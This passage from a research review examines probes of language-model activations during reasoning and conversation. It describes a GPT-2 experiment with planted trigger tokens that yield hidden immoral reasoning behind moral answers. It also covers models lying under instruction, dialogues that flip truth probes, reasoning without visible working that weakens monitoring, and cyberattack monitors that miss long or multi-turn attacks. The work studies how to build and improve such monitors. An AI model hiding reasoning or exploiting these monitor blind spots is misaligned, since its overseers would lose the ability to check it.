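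On the easy questions, the attention probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the hard questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on the easy set and 0.01 on the hard set. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.44 and 0.23, so its text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

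Boppana and colleagues call the surplus reasoning performative. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about what "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% confidence to option B before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

The gap on easy questions exists partly because the monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to say that it couldn't tell unless the text pointed towards an option. The probe and the forced answer had no such restriction. DeepSeek-R1 also gets most easy questions right, so anyone who knows the subject could predict most of its answers from the question alone. Comparing the probe with such predictions would show how much it detects beyond the fact that the question is easy. The experiment does show that the model could have given the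 same answer with much less text.

Results for the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained on its outputs, fit this account. Averaged over the whole run, the attention probe predicted answers on the easy set with 88% accuracy for the full model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter version, and 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The smallest model seems to need to work through questions that the largest can answer from memory.

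A linear probe on one token's activation reached only 32%, barely above the 28% that an attention probe reached with shuffled labels. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't keep the answer at every token, but the answer's format may instead change during the run. They trained one linear probe per layer for all positions, and such a probe would fail if the format changed, even if every token contained the answer. Activations also strongly encode the step number, so they do change systematically as reasoning proceeds. Training a separate probe on the last token of each paragraph, then testing it on the last tokens of the other paragraphs, would distinguish the two explanations.

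At token 1,000, the attention probe's input includes tokens 1 to 999. If the answer is readable only at token 50, the probe can keep using that token for the rest of the run. Its high, flat curve therefore shows when the answer first became available, but not whether the model kept representing it afterwards.

Changes of mind in the text were less common when the probe was confident throughout. In 215 of 522 runs by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These runs contained 0.020 reversals, realisations or reconsiderations per paragraph, compared with 0.045 in the others. The paper's abstract says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in runs with large shifts in the probe, but they were still about half as common in the confident runs as in the others. Whether a shift in the probe came before or after the matching text varied between models and question sets.

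### An answer and a judgement of that answer

The final answer is not evaluative information. If a probe predicts with 95% confidence that a model will choose option B, the prediction doesn't show whether B is right or whether the model's activations contain any estimate of that. A model's answer can be completely settled and still be wrong. Evaluative information can also appear before an answer is settled. Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict a model's success before it had written a token, and on a hard problem it may have no answer at that point.

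The two labels can therefore become readable at different points in the same run. On a hard science question, the chance of success may be partly readable from the first token, because the question looks hard, while the answer becomes readable only near the end. On an easy question, both may be readable immediately. A researcher who used the answer as a substitute for the chance of success would date the evaluation too late on the hard question, and on the easy one could not tell which of the two the probe had detected.

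The attention probe's confidence closely matched how often its predictions were right, so high confidence in B is some evidence that B is correct. But this link may be a property of the probe and the questions. To show that the activations contain a separate judgement of correctness, researchers could collect runs that all settle on option B and train a probe to tell the runs where B is right from those where it is wrong. They would need to match the two sets of questions for difficulty.

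### Stopping the reasoning early

The distinction matters in practice because developers can end a run either when the answer has stopped changing or when it is probably right. Zhang and colleagues used the second rule, ending the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed a threshold. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy, which implies that the models often continued after reaching a correct answer, even though their activations indicated that it was correct.

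Boppana and colleagues used the attention probe's confidence in one of the four options and took the answer from the probe instead of letting the model write it.

| Questions | Confidence needed to stop | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (easy) | 95% | 68% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard) | 80% | 50% | 97% |

The paper's abstract gives token savings of up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, at similar accuracy. These figures evidently depend on the threshold and on how much accuracy a developer is willing to lose. For easy questions, a developer could more simply request an answer without any reasoning, which would save nearly all the tokens. The probe is most useful when easy and hard questions are mixed and nobody knows in advance which is which.

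Methods that don't use activations are a baseline that probes have to beat to justify the extra access they require. David describes one such method, HALT-CoT, which stops the reasoning once the model's predictions concentrate on one answer. On school mathematics, it cut 15 to 30% of the tokens while staying within about 0.4 points of the accuracy of full reasoning.

### Predicting whether a response will be safe

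Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) also tracked harm through the reasoning in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, which tested open reasoning models. Developers had fine-tuned these models on mathematics and science, which had weakened their tendency to refuse. Every request was harmful and the label was whether the final response was safe, so a probe could not predict the label just by recognising harmful topics.

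The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence. On the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B, after complete reasoning of up to 500 tokens, it identified safe responses with an F1 score of 69 out of 100. Random guessing that matched the share of safe responses scored 27, and GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 from the text. The reasoning was often misleading to read. In some runs, for example, it stated that a request was illegal, but the model then complied. The probe's advantage was smaller on other models, and on two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a text classifier ranked the responses at least as well as the probe.

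The score rose steadily as more of the reasoning became available, from about 50 with none of it to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The starting score is well above chance, so the forecast relies partly on the request, presumably because the model refuses some kinds of request more reliably than others. Chan and colleagues estimate that a useful forecast needs about half of the reasoning.

They also ran part of a temporal generalization test. They trained some probes specifically for each combination of sentences already written and sentences still to come. They trained others only on the ends of completed reasoning and applied them unchanged to earlier points. The reused probes did better than the ones trained for specific combinations.

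The information is then stable by the usual criterion. But the probes trained for particular points may have been poor. With enough data, a probe trained for one point should do at least as well there as a probe trained elsewhere, and this benchmark has only 313 requests. The early labels are also noisier, since the model can still change course in the next 50 sentences. The result makes a complete change in the information's format unlikely, but a partial change could have gone unnoticed.

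### A refusal score that drops at the end

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) applied one fixed probe to every token. They trained it on the last layer's activation at the final token of 256 examples, which were either refusals of harmful requests or ordinary replies to ordinary requests. The refusal score is the probe's estimated probability of refusal. To compare runs of different lengths, they rescaled the token positions in each run to a scale of 0 to 100.

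In models that often complied with harmful requests, the score climbed gradually during the reasoning, then levelled off at about the same height as in related models that refuse reliably. It dropped sharply in the last few tokens, where fixed formatting closes the reasoning. In the models that refuse reliably, it hardly fell there and sometimes rose. The drop was larger in deeper layers.

Yin and colleagues' refusal score stays high until the last moment, even though Chan and colleagues' probe can forecast compliance from half of the reasoning. The training data probably explain the difference. Yin and colleagues contrasted refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so their probe could succeed by detecting harm, refusal or both. Chan and colleagues compared only harmful requests with each other. Zhao and colleagues had already found that models represent harmfulness and refusal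 separately, at different tokens of the prompt. The plateau in the refusal score may therefore show that the model still represents the request as harmful, and the later drop may mark the point where the coming response begins to dominate the activation.

A shifted average could also contribute to the drop, since the score is a probability and the closing tokens differ from ordinary text. Models that show no drop close their reasoning with the same formatting, which counts against this explanation, although each model represents that formatting in its own way. Computing the AUROC at each position between runs that end in refusal and runs that don't would make the timing clearer, because a shift common to all runs can't affect it. Training a new probe at the closing tokens to recognise harmful requests would also help. If it succeeds, information about harm is still present after the refusal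 score has fallen.

### Continuous thoughts

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) asked whether a probe can detect immoral reasoning behind a harmless-looking answer when a model reasons in continuous thoughts instead of words. Nobody can read these thoughts to label them, so Ramjee trained the behaviour into GPT-2 (124 million parameters), using 12,000 short social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. During training, two special tokens determined which line of reasoning went with which answer.

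| Condition | First trigger | Second trigger | Reasoning in training | Moral answers in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Absent | Absent | Moral | 94.2% |
| Armed | Present | Absent | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Control | Absent | Present | Moral | 93.8% |
| Release | Present | Present | Immoral | 12.4% |

The training gradually replaced the written reasoning with continuous thoughts, and Ramjee used six of them in testing. The armed condition is the most interesting because the model has learned to pair immoral reasoning with a moral answer.

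Ramjee trained a separate linear probe at each thought to distinguish release from control runs, which give different answers. Ramjee then tested whether each probe could distinguish armed from baseline runs, which give nearly the same answers.

| Thought | Release or control (training pair) | Armed or baseline (transfer) | AUROC of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% | 0.951 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% | 0.922 |
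| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% | 0.874 |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% | 0.803 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% | 0.724 |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% | 0.651 |

In Ramjee's interpretation, the model plans immorally in its first thoughts and then suppresses the plan. In a three-dimensional plot, armed runs began near release runs and moved towards the baseline, which is consistent with this interpretation.

The transfer scores alone can't distinguish fading from recoding. Every probe is tested at the thought it was trained on, so the scores measure transfer only between conditions, not between steps. By thought 6, the armed information may have faded, or it may equally well be present in a direction the probe doesn't use. The probe learned from release runs, where the easiest thing to detect at that stage is probably the immoral answer about to come. A shifted threshold explains little of the decline, because if the noise follows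 a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.651 corresponds to an accuracy of about 61% at the best threshold, close to the 58.3% observed.

The deciding experiment is to train a probe on the armed and baseline runs at each of the six thoughts, then test every probe at all six, which gives a six-by-six matrix of results.

| Probe trained and tested at thought 6 | Probe trained at thought 1, tested at thought 6 | Verdict |
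|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Stable, and the release-trained probe had missed it |
| Works | Fails | Transformed |
| Fails | Fails | Transient |

The matrix would need one more control, because in both of Ramjee's pairs the first trigger is present on one side and absent on the other. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting traces of the trigger token instead of immoral reasoning. Those traces might also weaken from one thought to the next, which would produce the same decline. The baseline runs could instead contain a third token, one that always accompanies moral reasoning and moral answers, in the trigger's place. A probe could then no longer succeed just by detecting that a trigger was present, but it could still learn to tell the two tokens apart. Using several tokens of each kind, and testing the probe on tokens left out of its training, would solve that problem too.

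Fading is also plausible because an armed run without the second trigger ends in a moral answer, so the immoral reasoning is no longer needed. But the study is a demonstration on a very small model with one type of continuous reasoning, and Ramjee chose six thoughts because that number separated the four behaviours most clearly. A model that developed hidden motives without planted triggers might represent them quite differently, and they might stay readable for a longer or shorter time.

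### When models need no visible working

The token axis is useful only if the relevant computation happens while the model is writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

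One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

If a model answers a hard problem in its first few tokens, there are almost no tokens between the question and the answer. An onset measured by token position will then fall at the first position, however long the internal computation took. Something similar already happens with easy questions in DeepSeek-R1, whose answers are readable before the reasoning starts. Comparing layers locates the onset more precisely in that case, since Boppana and colleagues could read the answer from about layer 20 onwards but not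 in earlier layers.

For such models, researchers should therefore use layers as the main axis and record every layer at the last tokens of the question and the first tokens of the answer. In looped models like the one Kirin studied, the loops are another axis. When a model does write out its reasoning, a grid of layers and token positions can show whether evaluative information appears during the reasoning or was already there when it began. Only the developers of models like GPT-6 Astra, or evaluators they give access to, could make these recordings for those models.

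## Turns of a conversation

A user can argue with a model, set up a game or draw it into a role, and each may change what a probe detects. Most research on conversation turns tracks factuality (whether a statement is true) rather than value, but probes for harm or preference raise the same problems of interpretation.

### Answers that change sides

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma-3-27B yes-or-no questions at different points in a conversation. They supplied both answers to each question and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers, using generic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. "Yes" was the factual answer to half of the questions, so the regression could not separate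 the answers by the word alone.

They summarise the result as a margin, added up over all the questions:

margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the factual answer scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, the question contributes 3. If the two scores are swapped, it contributes −3. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the contribution.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and two example questions with reversed answers followed. The margin for held-out questions was negative within three turns. A direction fitted to questions about ethics also reversed, and both results appeared with more noise in Qwen3-14B. But in an empty conversation, the factual answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, so the probe may have learned which answer is expected rather than which is factual. Lampinen and colleagues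 therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, with the true answers still labelled as factual.

The improved probe still reversed in longer dialogues. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers replayed both scripts as if Gemma had written the model's side. Margins for questions on the dialogue's own subject became negative, while those for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The share of questions that Gemma answered correctly followed a similar pattern:

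| Questions | Empty conversation | After the consciousness dialogue | After the chakras dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Accuracy on generic facts probably holds up because neither dialogue gives any reason to doubt them. Questions about the model's identity are closer to the subject of a dialogue in which it claims to be a god, and accuracy on them fell further. The reversal on chakras is clearer than the one on machine consciousness, where people dispute the right answers.

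The reversal first appeared around layers 24 to 26 of 62, where factuality first became reliably readable, and persisted in later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. A live conversation with Gemma gave similar results to the replayed script. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, so unusual content alone is not enough to cause the reversal.

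The stability of generic facts also depends on the probe. Contrast-consistent search finds a truth direction without labels by requiring the probabilities of two opposite answers to sum to one. With this method, even generic questions often scored below chance after a long dialogue.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering with a different direction. They fitted it at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". Adding this direction made "Yes" more likely for the chakras questions in an empty conversation, but made "No" more likely after the chakras dialogue. For the consciousness questions, it had similar effects before and after the dialogue. Steering that works in a short exchange therefore may not have the same effect later. Because the direction and the token were different, the experiment can't show whether the factuality direction itself affects answers.

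### Reversed code or changed judgement

When a direction turns by 180°, the AUROC falls far below 0.5. It can fall just as far when the direction stays the same but the model treats different claims as true, either because its judgement has changed or because it is playing a role. Preference probes have the same problem, because an evil persona can change which tasks they score higher.

The choice of label determines which explanation a probe's score seems to support. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.10 on the chakras questions when answers are labelled by truth in the world. If the dialogue reverses every answer, labelling them by what is true within the dialogue raises the AUROC to 0.90, with the same activations and weights. The first score suggests that the code has reversed, and the second suggests that it is stable.

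Control questions whose answers are the same under both labels can help distinguish a general reversal of the code from a change in which claims the model treats as true. A general reversal would flip the controls too. In the two long dialogues, the controls kept their sign, so the model was probably treating different claims as true. The opposite-day rule applies to every question, so that test has no such controls and its reversal remains ambiguous. The opposite-day test was also the only test of the ethics direction.

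Two further results suggest role-playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the factuality scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. When the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the margin recovered substantially but stayed below zero. The added turn also lowered the margin on generic facts, which served as controls, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A modest drop on the controls therefore doesn't prove that the model encodes factuality in a new way.

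*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) separates the two labels by using statements that are false today but that a historical figure would have believed. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through an aether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model broadly misaligned, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and that model defended 56% of its false claims.

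Playing a role therefore does not always move a truth probe far, but the chakras dialogue reversed one, possibly because the model's side of that dialogue had already asserted the disputed claims for several turns. The two studies also used different models and probes, so this explanation is untested.

Context can also change a probe's output without changing what is true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether a probe depends on what the text asserts or on the model's own assessment of it. In Llama 2 7B, one probe gave answers to school science questions an average probability of 0.78 after supporting statements presented as correct, 0.59 after the same statements presented as incorrect, and 0.50 with no statements at all. If the output fully followed the labels, the average should have dropped to 0.50 or below, and if it ignored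 them, the average should have stayed at 0.78, so the probe reflects a mixture of the text's assertions and the model's assessment. Unrelated statements changed its output nearly as much as relevant ones.

The closest evidence on expected success comes from *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026). Tran trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was right, then applied it unchanged to the answer after the user's next message. When the user pressed for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649. The model could still assess correctness, since asking it whether its current answer was true separated right from wrong answers as well as before (0.852 and 0.862).

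When the user only asked the model to answer again, the probe's estimated chance of success rose by an average of 0.32 for wrong answers that stayed wrong. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. On held-out questions, the result also appeared in Llama-3-8B but not in four other models. Training a new probe after the user's persuasion would show whether the format had changed too.

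### Instructions to lie

Telling a model to lie makes the expected answer differ from the true one within a single turn. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively, and recorded the activation just before the answer. Llama 3.1 8B judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one.

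To find where the activations diverged, they used sparse autoencoders and averaged each feature over all the statements. The honest and neutral averages stayed close at every layer, with cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% of active features shared. The honest and deceptive averages were much further apart. In Llama, the gap appeared between layers 10 and 16 and was widest at layer 16 of 32. In Gemma 2 9B, it was widest around layer 21 of 42.

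These averages combine true and false statements, so they mainly measure how far the instruction moved all the activations together. Words such as "dishonest" in the prompt could cause that movement even if the direction that represents truth stayed the same.

Probes remained accurate under all three instructions. The table gives the average accuracy of a probe designed to handle negated statements, measured at the layers with the widest split.

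| Model and layer | Honest | Neutral | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 82.6% | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 82.5% | 84.7% | 84.2% |

Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the answer. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, using the instructed answer as the label. Under the deceptive instruction, that label is the opposite of the truth, so a newly trained probe can predict either equally well by flipping the sign of its weights. The scores show that the information is still readable, but not whether a probe for truth would still work under the deceptive instruction.

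Applying the honest-condition probe to the deceptive activations would test that directly. An AUROC well above 0.5 would mean that the old direction still tracks truth. An AUROC well below 0.5 would mean that the direction tracks the answer the model is about to give, or that the encoding of truth has reversed. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that truth is encoded in a new format.

### Checking old and new probes at each turn

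These steps separate the explanations for a reversed score:

1. Write target questions that the conversation disputes and control questions with fixed answers. Include some controls on the same subject, such as whether the idea of chakras comes from India, in case only that subject's code reverses.
2. At each turn, ask every question in its own copy of the conversation, so that the questions don't affect one another.
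3. Apply the original probe to both sets.
4. Train a new probe at that turn on the controls only, then test it on held-out controls and on the targets.
5. Score the targets under both labels, truth in the world and truth within the dialogue.
6. Repeat the test with unrelated text of the same length in place of the conversation.

The controls must determine the new probe's sign. If the probe were trained on the targets, it would take whichever sign matched their labels and succeed in every case.

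The AUROCs below are invented. They show three ways the same conversation might look by turn 8, with truth in the world as the label.

| | Old probe, controls | New probe, controls | Old probe, targets | New probe, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Turn 8, code reversed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Turn 8, code replaced | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Turn 8, different claims treated as true | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

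On the targets, the old probe scores almost the same for a reversed code (0.11) and a changed set of claims (0.12), so testing it alone would not distinguish them. The new probe does, scoring 0.89 for the reversed code and 0.11 for the changed claims. If the label is truth within the dialogue and every target answer changes, the 0.12 and 0.11 in the last row become 0.88 and 0.89.

Neither probe can distinguish a model that has changed its judgement from one that is playing a role, so researchers also need to test behaviour. They can challenge the model's claims or ask for its own view. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) used the second approach with language-model agents after a group discussion. When the question asked what the agent itself believed, 86.4% of the agents' false answers stayed false and 9.1% became true. Most of the errors were therefore not just reports of the group's conclusion,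 although an agent can also give its "own" view in character.

### Monitors trained on short exchanges

A monitor can fail on long inputs even if its code hasn't changed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on requests embedded in very long prompts full of computer code.

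| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes learn their weights the same way and differ only in how they combine the tokens' scores. Harm was evidently still detectable in the long prompts, but averaging hid it. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

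The moving average solves this but raises false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A probe that combined attention with short windows, trained without any long prompts, missed only 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. It still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes worked well on short exchanges ending in a lie but poorly when even a little more conversation followed the lie. They had centred the activations, so a simple shift in the average doesn't explain the drop. Ending every training and test conversation with the same request to check for lies restored much of the accuracy, and an unrelated request to count letters helped less, so the changed ending was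 part of the problem. But these probes were trained on conversations that included the request, so adding it may not help a probe trained without it.

Developers can't assume that a monitor's accuracy on short exchanges will hold in long ones. They should measure misses and false alarms separately at each length, and include conversations containing arguments for false or harmful claims. Generic control questions can reveal a general failure, but they would not have revealed the chakras reversal. For a factual claim, developers can also score the same statement in an empty conversation and investigate if the two scores disagree. That check doesn't work for a request that is harmful only because of earlier turns, so developers need to train and test monitors for such requests on whole conversations.
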